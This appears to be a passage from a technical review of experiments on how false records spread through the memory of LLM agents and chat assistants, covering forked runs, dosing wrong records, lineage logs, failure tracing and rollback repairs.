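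Xiao and colleagues used forked runs to study chat assistants. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, with a larger model playing the user. The conversations covered six kinds of information: constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, personal details and routines. At turn 3, the assistant gave either a correct reply or one with a single false statement, and they followed the error for the next 12 turns.

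To separate the error's two routes, through the assistant's memory and through the user's next question, the researchers ran each conversation four times:

| Run | Reply passed to the memory | Reply passed to the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | Correct |
| Memory route | False | Correct |
| Question route | Correct | False |
| Both routes | False | False |

Each effect is the error rate in one of the other runs minus the rate in the clean run, and the total effect uses the run with both routes. Suppose the error appears in 0% of clean runs, 30% of runs with only the first route, 20% of runs with only the second, and 40% of runs with both. The total effect is then 40 percentage points, while the separate effects add up to 50, so the routes overlap by 10. In the actual results, the overlap was usually positive or close to zero.

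Xiao and colleagues measured four outcomes at every turn:

- **Stored:** the memory contains the false statement just before the assistant replies.
- **Stated:** the assistant's ordinary reply asserts the false statement or relies on it.
- **Elicited:** the assistant repeats the error when asked directly about the fact. The question is the same in all four runs.
- **Preferred:** the model gives a false answer a higher probability than a correct one. The score is the average log-probability per token of the false answer minus that of the correct answer, in bits. An increase of one bit means that the false answer's probability per token has doubled relative to the correct answer's.

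These are the total effects:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations analyzed | 125 | 120 |
| Stored, 1 turn later | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Elicited, 1 turn later | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Preferred, 1 turn later | 2.7 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Stated, 1 turn later | 0.584 | 0.642 |
| Stated, 12 turns later | 0.040 | 0.067 |

By the last turn, the error appeared in the ordinary replies of only 5 more conversations than in the clean runs for Qwen, and 8 more for OLMo. But a conversation can move on to other subjects, and the error lasted longer in the store and in answers to the direct question. An experimenter who read only the ordinary replies would think the error had disappeared sooner than it had. In a task stream, a held-out task that depends on the seeded record can replace the direct question, as long as the agent attempts it with a frozen copy of the store.

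The memory route had a larger effect than the question route on what the assistant stored, revealed under questioning and preferred. How long the error lasted depended on the type of memory. In the main experiment, a model rewrote one block of memory after every turn, and the stored error gradually faded. When the system kept each turn as a separate entry, the error remained, mostly because nothing deleted the entries. Whether a later search returns the wrong entry matters more than whether it stays in memory.

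A language model judged the first three outcomes. A different model repeated all 35,280 judgments and agreed with 91.9% of them. It found fewer errors overall, but the total effect had the same direction at every turn.

The experiment is a limited guide to agents because both assistants used small models, with 7 billion parameters, and held conversations rather than working through tasks. The researchers also kept only the conversations in which the false reply put the error in memory and the correct reply did not, so the stored effect of 1.00 after one turn is a result of that selection. If the error had no effect in the excluded conversations, the first stated effects would be 0.51 and 0.53 instead of 0.584 and 0.642.

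The outcome measures also count repetitions of one statement. But an agent that copies a faulty date filter may produce a different wrong number on every task, so a task-stream experiment has to count all wrong outputs as well as exact repetitions.

### Repairing the memory or its surroundings

Forked runs can also test repairs, because the clean copy shows what a full recovery would look like. Xiao and colleagues restored the memory, the dialogue or both just before the third turn after the error. They then asked direct questions about the fact in the remaining turns, using only the Qwen model and the rewritten memory.

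| Restored | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | |
| Dialogue | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The percentages are shares of an effect that was already fairly small. Restoring memory lowered the error rate by 12.5 percentage points. The separate reductions add up to almost the same amount as the joint reduction, so each repair fixed a largely different part of the problem.

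A fixed list of tasks removes the question route, but an agent that edits files or a database can still carry an error forward outside its memory. The four-run design still works if its runs cover every combination of a correct or wrong record and a correct or wrong environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* shows why both matter. It tested corrections at 319 points where an agent had already saved a wrong value. The agent got 66% of later targets right with a truthful note beside the recorded error, compared with 51% with a neutral note of the same length. Making the record look clean while the wrong value remained in the environment was worse than making no edit.

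A repair can also correct the current answer but leave the cause in place, which a check of that answer alone would miss. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on 150 failures caused by faulty records. Their method removes the faulty records and unsupported material derived from them, then reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. It produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired store again, the failure recurred 26.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% when the language model chose the repairs.

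### False facts, missing facts and other copies

The kind of error affects how long it survives and how much damage it does. *MemDoctor* planted several kinds in assistants that remember text and images. Each time, the researchers chose a question that the system had answered correctly, altered the records behind the answer, carried the altered memory through all later updates, and asked the question again. A control edit only reordered the sentences, or added a neutral word if there was just one.

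| Planted error | Cases | Still in memory at the end | Wrong answers | Wrong answers after the control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact left out | 130 | 65% | 28% | 3% |
| False value | 133 | 80% | 45% | 2% |

When a false value led to a wrong answer, the system quoted an affected record as evidence 97% of the time. Someone who checked only whether the answer matched its source would have approved nearly all of these wrong answers.

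The control edits were necessary because an agent's later outputs can change even when the facts do not. Across all types of planted error, 267 answers became wrong. Of these, 209 became correct again when the researchers restored only the altered fact, and 3 stayed wrong. The other 55, about a fifth, were chance failures or also occurred with the control edit, so the planted error did not cause them.

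False values did most of their harm when no other record supplied the correct fact. They raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 points in those cases and by 10 points in the rest. This difference overstates the protection that a backup record gives, because the researchers counted a backup as present only if the system could still answer correctly after the edit. They would have missed a correct record that the system ignored in favor of the false value.

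Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, counted a fact as backed up if an intact turn in the conversation contained it, whether or not the agent answered correctly. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its memory each night. Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted some of the day's turns. When 40% of turns contained wrong details or came from the wrong day, the agent answered 40% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 75% without corruption, even though at least one turn with the right answer was intact. A second copy of a fact thus protects it less than the *MemDoctor* figures suggest, although the two systems are very different.

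Models are also less likely to copy errors about facts they know well. In some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the false records named the wrong capital city. When every record the models could see was false, they repeated a falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for the facts they knew best. An experimenter who plants errors about famous facts will probably underestimate copying in work that depends on private data.

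Neither *MemDoctor* nor Zou's experiment measures compounding, because the agent's answers to the test questions do not enter memory or change the later conversation.

### How a seeded excess fades

In a store that only grows, even a harmful seeded error can seem to fade. The two-probability model described earlier, in which an agent errs with probability a after retrieving a correct record and b after retrieving a wrong one, shows how. Call the seeded store's share of wrong records minus the clean store's share the excess. On average, the excess shrinks as a power of store size:

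excess at size n = starting excess × (n / starting size)^−(1 − b + a)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the power is −0.6. Suppose a store has 100 records and its wrong share has settled at one third. The experimenter makes about 17 correct records wrong in the seeded copy, which raises its wrong share to one half and creates an excess of 16.7 points. By the time both stores have 1,000 records, the excess has fallen to 16.7 × 10^−0.6, or about 4.2 points.

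This looks like recovery, but the number of extra wrong records has risen from 17 to 42. The share falls only because the store has grown faster than the errors have spread. The useful comparison is with an agent that ignores its records, for which b equals a and the original 17 errors are merely diluted:

| Records in the store | Agent ignores records (b = 0.2) | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
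| 100 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The fourth copy in the forking procedure measures the dilution directly, because it keeps the seed but takes all its new records from the clean run. At 1,000 records, compounding would account for the difference between 4.2 and 1.7 points.

The effect on accuracy is smaller still, because the error rate rises by only b − a = 0.4 times the excess in the store. The rise averages about 5 percentage points over the first 100 tasks after the fork and 1.6 points over the 100 tasks after the store reaches 1,000 records. If task results were independent, an experimenter would need about 12 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting the early effect and about 130 pairs for the late one.

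Measuring the effect on related tasks is much more efficient, because each search chooses among fewer records. Suppose the agent works through a family of five tasks and retrieves only records from that family, and the record of the first task is wrong in one copy and correct in the other. The same model predicts 40 additional errors per hundred attempts at the second task and 19 at the fifth.

When a wrong record is planted also matters. In the model, one extra wrong record planted in a store of 100 leads to an average of 2.5 extra wrong records by the time the store has 1,000. One planted at 1,000 has had no time to produce others. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect of timing when they added correct records. Their stores began with 90% false records, and 15 of the next 150 records were guaranteed to be correct. The share of runs that ended with mostly false stores was 20% when these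 15 came first, 33% when they were evenly spaced, 40% when they came last, and 47% when there were none. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a much larger repeat.

For stores that instead overwrite their entries, *RoMeRL* proves limits on how long an error lasts. If each update repairs a wrong entry with probability at least λ, the error lasts at most 1/λ updates on average, and its chance of surviving r updates is at most (1 − λ)^r. With λ = 0.1, those limits are 10 updates on average and a 4.2% chance of surviving 30. The wrong entry may still cause errors elsewhere before an update repairs it.

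Averages also hide the split that Chen and colleagues found between mostly clean and mostly false stores. Two of their runs used the same language model but different invented facts, and in each, seven of the eight records shown to the agent at the first step were false. In one run, the agent answered correctly anyway, and 7% of its store was false at the end, compared with 99% in the other run, where the agent copied the falsehood. Results from forked runs should therefore include the outcome of every fork as well as the average difference.

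### Stores that are half or three-quarters wrong

Some studies add so many wrong records that their effect is easy to see. This can be a good test of a filter, but it doesn't necessarily measure how errors spread.

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests a write rule in which a language model rates how well the source supports each new fact. Half of the facts offered to the store are deliberately wrong. When the agent stored everything, the wrong share stayed at 50% for all 100 turns, because the new facts came from a prepared list and did not depend on the agent's earlier answers. In the two-probability model, a and b were both 0.5. The measurements therefore don't show the "contamination cascade" that Zhang and Li describe, in which errors compound over time.

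The gap between the filtered and unfiltered agents widened. With the filter, the share of wrong records fell below 3% by turn 90, and the question-answering score (F1, from 0 to 1) rose to 0.88. Without it, the score leveled off at 0.45. This is good evidence that wrong records harm answers and that the filter works on these facts, which came from short, unambiguous texts.

The filter did less well on real conversations. Zhang and Li planted 50 pairs of correct and false facts in one collection and 41 in another. The filter admitted 15 of the 50 false facts and 22 of the 41, as calculated from the reported shares of correct facts that it accepted and of accepted facts that were wrong. It admitted them even though Zhang and Li had already stored the correct facts in memory, where the filter could use them. Those correct facts also kept the question-answering scores almost the same with and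 without the filter, so the scores can't show how much harm the admitted errors would do.

Filters that compare new facts with the store can also increase the share of false facts if most of the store is already false. Chen and colleagues tested a rule that admitted whatever the majority supported. When the stores started out 90% false, the rule rejected corrections and raised the false share to 99.3% for every model.

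Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an even higher share of planted records to test TraceRetain, a method for choosing which records to keep. The agent worked through 100 household tasks in ALFWorld. After each task, Reddy stored the real episode and three artificial failures for the same task, so 75% of the records were artificial. A retrieved record counted as relevant if it described a success on a similar task.

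| What the store keeps | Tasks solved, clean | Tasks solved, with added failures | Relevant records, clean | Relevant records, with added failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88 | 88 | | |
| Everything | 99 | 95 | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Newest 50 records | 97 | 94 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| 50 chosen by TraceRetain | 97 | 97 | 16.9% | 16.6% |

The added failures greatly reduced the share of relevant records in two of the stores but had little effect on success. A loss of three or four tasks in a single run could be chance, and every agent with memory still solved more tasks than the agent without it. The effect may have been small partly because each record includes its outcome, so the agent can recognize the failures. A failed episode labeled as a success would be a stricter test of copying.

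When three of every four new records are artificial, a store of the newest 50 holds only 12 or 13 real episodes. This explains why its share of relevant records fell by a factor of about four, from 15.8% to 3.8%. The store lost useful records as well as gaining bad ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failures.

On the clean stream, Reddy found no sign that memory deteriorated over 100 or 200 tasks, but the memory held few failures that could have caused it to. The agent that kept everything failed only one of the 100 tasks in the run above and 8 of the 200 in a longer one. The stores Reddy tested therefore contained either about 1% to 4% failures or, in one case, more than 75%.

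### Why several doses are better than one

An experiment that plants wrong records at a single high rate can show that they are capable of harm. It provides little evidence of how much harm they do at the rate an agent produces them itself, because the harm may not be proportional to the rate.

Suppose that an agent retrieves five records at random and follows a false claim only if at least three of them support it. This table compares the actual rate of copied errors with an estimate that scales down the result from the heaviest dose:

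| Wrong records in the store | Tasks with a copied error | Estimate scaled from the 40% dose |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 15.9% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 31.7% |

An experimenter who tested only the 40% dose and scaled the result down to 5% would overestimate the harm by a factor of more than 30. The same scaling would underestimate the harm for an agent that follows a wrong record whenever it sees even one.

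Zou's experiment is a real dose series. Each night, Zou corrupted 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the conversation turns, using either plausible wrong details or random text from *Moby-Dick*. These are the percentages of questions that the agent answered correctly after ten nights, averaged over three conversation histories:

| Corrupted turns | Wrong details | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
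| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

Across the full series of doses, wrong details caused a growing loss, while the dip with random text was probably chance, even though the two types of corruption look equally harmful at the 20% dose. In one run with 40% random text, the agent's memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted and nothing from *Moby-Dick*. A similar run with wrong details had only one such note. Errors that an agent can easily recognize are therefore a poor substitute for plausible ones, even in large numbers.

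The series is less informative about small doses. Scores varied by up to 5 points between histories, so the results can't distinguish no harm at a 5% dose from the 2-point loss that a proportional effect would predict.

Chen and colleagues found an effect that was far from proportional. They started one model with stores that were 10%, 30%, 50% or 90% false, and the stores ended up mostly false in 50%, 70%, 75% and 68% of runs, respectively. One false record in ten was therefore enough to produce a false majority in half of the runs. The small drop at 90% means little, because there were only 20 runs at each of the three lower levels.

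The measured effect of the search method also depended on the dose. In a separate test, switching from random retrieval to embedding search cut the share of runs with a false majority from 53% to 3% when the store began 10% false. When it began 90% false, the same switch raised the share from 93% to 100%. An experimenter who tested only the 90% dose would have concluded that embedding search was slightly harmful.

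A useful series of error rates to test includes zero, the agent's natural rate, and several higher rates. The natural rate can vary widely, from Reddy's 1% to the 42% that Asadolahi and colleagues found among the trusted records of an agent that graded itself.

In a stream with 60 families of related tasks, an experimenter could plant one wrong record in 0, 6, 12 or 24 randomly chosen families. If the error rate also rises in the families without a planted record as more records are planted, the errors are spreading beyond the tasks that the wrong records describe. Separate forks could vary how many of the records retrieved for a task are wrong, since one wrong record among five may have little effect but three may change the answer.

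## Tracing wrong lessons to later lessons

An experimenter who plants an error knows where it starts. But when an agent writes a wrong lesson by itself, researchers may not notice until the lesson has shaped dozens of episodes and a model has drawn new lessons from those episodes. To find those later records, researchers need a lineage, a log of which earlier records were in the agent's context when it produced each new record.

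### What to log

The log needs at least four things:

- A permanent identifier for every record. When a model rewrites or merges a lesson, the result needs a new identifier, and the old one has to stay in the log even after the agent deletes the record.
- Every record in the prompt during each task.
- The episodes and earlier lessons that the model could see when it wrote each new lesson.
- The new lessons that the write rule rejected, as well as the ones it stored.

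*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing an agent's evidence, also recommends recording each update's time, author, supporting evidence and type of change. Otherwise, a direct observation and a model's guess about it can look the same in the store.

The list of records should come from the prompt. Some systems ask the model to name the records it used, but Xu and colleagues found that agents often copy a record without mentioning it.

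### A lineage for the lamp rule

If the agent with the false lamp rule had kept writing to its store and had graded its own work, the lineage might look like this:

| Record | What it is | Written from | Lesson in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Pencil episode, a real success | | None |
| L1 | Lesson: the task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is beside it | E1 | |
| E2 | Vase episode, a failure that the agent graded as a success | | L1 |
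| L2 | Lesson: to examine an object, switch on the nearest lamp and stop | E2 | |
| E3 | Bowl episode, another failure | | L2 |

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues define a lesson's parents as all the lessons that were in view during the episodes it was drawn from. L1 is a parent of L2 because it was in view during E2, even though the model that wrote L2 saw only E2.

Deleting L1 removes one row of the table, but the agent can still retrieve E2, L2 and E3, and a model that reads E2 can write the same rule again. Deleting all four wrong records would still leave E1, the accurate episode from which the model first drew the false rule.

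*Forget the Lineage* (2026) defines a record's "lineage closure" as the record and everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. The closure of L1 is L1, E2, L2 and E3. A closure can also include sound material. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent her new door code on Monday, and the agent writes a summary of the day. The summary belongs to the closure of every message sent on Monday, so deleting the closure of any one message would remove the whole summary.

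One remedy is to rebuild such records from the remaining sources. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests this in a best case, using summaries with a complete lineage. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) applies a similar idea to summaries, saved results and reusable skills. Neither approach can repair a descendant that is missing from the log.

### Three probabilities

Wang and colleagues divide an error's return into three steps, all within a single attempt to write a lesson. They call a lesson "flagged" if the agent did worse on the tasks where it retrieved that lesson.

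- q is the probability that the model writes the new lesson from at least one episode that had a flagged lesson in view.
- α (alpha) is the probability that the new lesson is flagged, given that exposure.
- η (eta) is the probability that the write rule stores the new lesson, given that it is flagged and had that exposure.

If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.5, their product is 0.10, so one attempt in ten adds a flagged lesson with a flagged parent. The total rate of flagged lessons can be higher, because some come from episodes with no flagged lesson in view.

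Each probability has a different repair. Keeping exposed episodes away from the lesson-writing model reduces q to zero, and a write rule that rejects every flagged lesson reduces η to zero.

α alone does not determine how many flagged lessons each flagged lesson produces, because a single lesson can be in view during many tasks, and those episodes can feed many new lessons. With an α of 0.4 and an η of 0.5, a flagged lesson leads to an average of four stored lessons with flags if those episodes feed 20 new lessons, and 0.4 if they feed two.

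α also counts lessons that would have been flagged anyway. Suppose that 30% of lessons from unexposed episodes are flagged. Exposure then adds only 10 percentage points, and the 20 new lessons include one extra stored lesson with a flag instead of four.

### Flagged parents and flagged descendants

Wang and colleagues tested the agent on held-out tasks with its memory frozen. They flagged a lesson if the agent had retrieved it at least three times and the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it did not.

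In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged than other lessons. The largest gap was 0.55, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld. Rates of 75% and 20%, for example, would give a gap of that size.

Wang and colleagues warn that this is only an association, because an agent may retrieve certain lessons mostly on hard tasks. In an extreme case, if no lesson had any effect and the agent solved 90% of kitchen tasks and 30% of lamp tasks, every lamp lesson would be flagged and no kitchen lesson would be. Because lamp lessons also descend from lamp lessons, the gap between the two groups would be 1.00 even though no error had passed from parent to descendant.

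Three retrievals are also very few. If an agent solves half of its tasks with or without a harmless lesson, it has a 50% chance of failing at least two of the three tasks where it retrieves that lesson, which is enough to flag it. Even with 30 retrievals, the chance of a false flag is about 29%. Random flags tend to weaken a real association, but a parent and its descendant are often retrieved for the same held-out tasks, so the same chance failures can cause both to be flagged.

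The gaps were published without the number of lessons in each group, the share of lessons that qualified for a label, or a usable margin of error. If only four lessons had flagged parents, a single lesson would change that group's rate by 25 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also say they have not checked the totals against the original logs. The comparison group is mixed, too, because it includes lessons whose parents the agent retrieved too rarely to label.

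These rates cover only lessons the agent had already stored, so they combine the chance of writing a flagged lesson with the chance of keeping it. They therefore don't give values for α and η.

### Storing lessons or throwing them away

The same paper has stronger evidence that stored lessons can do harm. The agents worked through ten rounds of 50 tasks, with a held-out test after each round. These are the final success rates, averaged over three models and three benchmarks:

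| What the agent keeps | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Episodes and lessons | 49.3% |
| Episodes | 53.5% |
| Episodes, with temporary lessons | 59.9% |

Stored lessons were better than no memory on average, but adding them to stored episodes lowered success by about 4 points. The last row shows a method Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence, in which a model can write guidance for each task from similar episodes, and the agent discards that guidance when the task ends. The method also uses past results to choose what kind of guidance to write, or whether to write any, so discarding the guidance may account for only part of its lead.

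A narrower experiment kept the temporary guidance and changed only whether the agent stored it for later tasks:

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

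Storing the guidance removed nearly all the benefit of memory for Llama-4-Scout, but only a small part of it for Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld. With three runs per setting, the Llama losses are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, while the Qwen losses are borderline.

Wrong lessons that lead to more wrong lessons could explain these losses, but so could sound lessons that the agent retrieved for the wrong tasks, or old lessons that took up space in the prompt.

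Another of the paper's experiments suggests that lessons can greatly reduce an agent's success even when they don't lead to later lessons. GPT-5.5 screened Qwen's new WebShop lessons before they entered the store, which raised the success of the agent that kept only lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang and colleagues added a frozen set of screened lessons to the agent with temporary guidance, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Frozen lessons cannot add later lessons to the store, and a strong model had approved them. Either the screening missed important errors or sound lessons reduced the agent's success.

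### Planted good and bad skills

Wang and colleagues also tested the immediate effect of a lesson's content. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld. The two skills in each pair were meant for the same kind of task, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks under each condition:

| Skills available | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
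| Good | 40% |
| Bad | 20% |

The agent scored 20 points lower with bad skills than with good ones. Of that difference, 17 points came from losing useful advice and only 3 from the false advice.

If the agent attempted each task once, it solved 7 tasks with no skills, 12 with good skills and 6 with bad skills, one fewer than with no skills. The six-task difference between good and bad skills would be statistically significant only if the agent also solved, with good skills, every task it solved with bad ones. The skills were also frozen, so the experiment doesn't test whether bad skills lead to new bad ones.

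### Following the word "Haversine"

Researchers can follow an error with an unusual name through a store even without identifiers. Ye and colleagues found an example in WebArena's map tasks.

One task was to check whether a car could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page did not show a route. The agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and applied the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. It calculated 21.7 km, multiplied by about 1.3 to approximate the distance by road, estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes and answered yes.

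The checker looked only for the word "yes", so the agent passed. The lesson-writing model then stored the method as a "reliable fallback". Giving the model true outcomes did not prevent this, because the answer was correct.

Ye and colleagues counted how often the word "Haversine" appeared in the lessons that the agent retrieved for travel-time tasks. The earlier the Haversine strategy entered memory in a run, the more often the agent retrieved it later.

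Some of that pattern arises because earlier lessons have more chances to be retrieved. In a stream of 109 map tasks, a lesson that enters after task 10 has 99 later tasks in which it could be retrieved, while one that enters after task 60 has 49. Retrievals per remaining task would be a fairer measure of spread.

The count also measures exposure to the strategy, not use of it. An agent could retrieve the lesson and ignore it, or come up with the formula again on its own, as it did the first time. Counting how often the term appears in the agent's own work, with memory on and off, would help separate these cases.

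With ReasoningBank, the agent solved 48.6% of the map tasks in the default order, compared with 53.2% without memory. The formula may have contributed to the drop, but other lessons could be responsible, and because each agent was run only three times, the difference could be due to chance.

The method also requires the wrong lesson to contain a distinctive word. Ye and colleagues could search for lessons about "user confirmation", which appeared 26 times in three WebArena runs although no user was available to confirm anything. Searching for "lamp" would find the correct lamp lessons along with the false one.

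### Finding where an error began

Researchers can also start from a failure and look for its source. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemTrace* for systems that answer questions about long conversation histories. Their software logs each operation that writes, updates, searches or reads memory, together with its inputs and outputs.

They look for the "earliest decisive faulty operation", which is the first faulty step whose correction would have fixed the final answer, assuming that everything after it then worked properly. For example, if an assistant correctly stores a user's hotel preference, overwrites it with a wrong one, and later recommends the wrong hotel, the overwrite is the step they look for.

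Members of the research team studied 160 failures from four memory systems and identified the faulty operation in each, but nobody reran the systems to confirm that these operations caused the failures. Deng and colleagues then tested how often a language model chose the same operation.

MemTrace starts from the messages most relevant to the question and its correct answer, then follows their information forward through the log. A second method lets the model search the log for keywords, and a third presents the log all at once. These are the success rates with GPT-5.4:

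| Method | All four systems | A system that searches stored messages | Mem0, which extracts and updates facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log all at once | 18.8% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| Keyword search | 46.3% | 87.5% | 55.0% |
| MemTrace | 38.1% | 65.8% | 59.2% |

Keyword search did better than MemTrace overall and used about a sixth as many tokens. MemTrace did slightly better on Mem0, where more of the errors began while the system was writing or updating memory. Those errors are the most similar to a wrong lesson, but MemTrace's lead there amounts to fewer than two failures out of 40. With the smaller model GPT-4.1 mini, none of the methods found the right operation more than 15% of the time overall.

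MemTrace's accuracy on three of the systems rose from 44.2% to 58.3% when the model also received the messages containing the needed evidence and a description of how the system worked.

Tracing can be useful even at this level of accuracy. Deng and colleagues used it to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and Mem0's score on a set of conversation questions rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting prompts without tracing lowered the score to 44.7%. This experiment is also better evidence of cause than agreement with annotators, because Deng and colleagues changed the suspected operations and measured the result.

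### Undoing the damage

A lineage can guide repairs once somebody has identified the wrong record. The repair method of Wang, Yu and colleagues (a different team from Wang, Panaganti and Zhou) is called dependency-guided rollback. It follows the log forward from the wrong record through the agent's claims, plans, tool calls, answers and new records. Before rerunning any steps, it keeps every later item that has support from outside the affected chain.

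Its recovery and recurrence rates are easier to compare with those of other repairs as shares of all 150 test cases:

| Repair | Correct answer at first | Correct again when the agent reused the store | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 85.3% | 62.7% | 5.7 |
| Language model chooses the repairs | 77.3% | 68.0% | 9.8 |
| Rollback, rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
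| Delete the retrieved records | 34.0% | 19.3% | 4.1 |

Rollback produced the most correct answers at first but fell behind when the agent used the repaired store again. Of its 34 recurring failures, 25 involved outdated records that had survived a failed update or deletion. Many of these failures may have occurred because removing an old value does not restore the new value that should have replaced it.

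The main experiment used GPT-4o. With Gemini-3.6-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, rollback had lower recurrence than letting the language model choose the repairs, so rollback's disadvantage in the main experiment may depend on the model. On another 50 cases, most of which had several wrong records, rollback recovered 68.0% and the next best method recovered 54.0%.

These experiments are weak evidence about removing descendants from the store. In the main benchmark, 143 derived records were candidates for removal. The method classified 141 as independently supported and removed none of the 143. A single unaffected source counts as support, even if it supports only part of a record. If the model had written L2 from the vase episode and one unrelated clean episode, this check would probably have kept L2.

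### From exposure to cause

A lineage shows which records could have influenced a later one and, if the log is complete, which could not have done so through memory. Suppose a wrong lesson was in the agent's context during 12 of 200 tasks, and its descendants were in context during another 8. The lesson cannot have caused failures in the other 180 tasks through the memory store.

Showing that the lesson did cause one of the 20 possible failures, or led to a later wrong lesson, requires an intervention. In the lamp example, the same model wrote L1 and L2, and it might have drawn L2 from the vase task even if L1 had never existed. A researcher can test this by rerunning the steps between them:

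1. Rerun the vase task several times with L1 in the prompt and several times with a corrected version of L1.
2. Give the resulting episodes to the lesson-writing model, keeping its other inputs the same.
3. Compare how often it writes the false rule.

Suppose the false rule appears in 14 of 20 attempts with L1 and in 5 of 20 with the corrected version. L1 then raises the chance of writing the false rule from 25% to 70%. An estimate of L1's effect based only on exposed episodes would be the full 70%.

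Other substitutions can test whether the agent used a lesson's content at all. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) empties a lesson while keeping its heading, garbles its key parts, replaces it with unrelated advice, or fills it with meaningless symbols. If an agent fails just as often with meaningless symbols as with the wrong lesson, the lesson's false content is probably not causing the failures.

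Measuring how far an error spreads over many later tasks still requires forked runs with a seeded error. The lineage can reduce the compute these runs need by showing which lessons have the most descendants and when each first entered the prompt, so the experimenter can fork the run just before that point.
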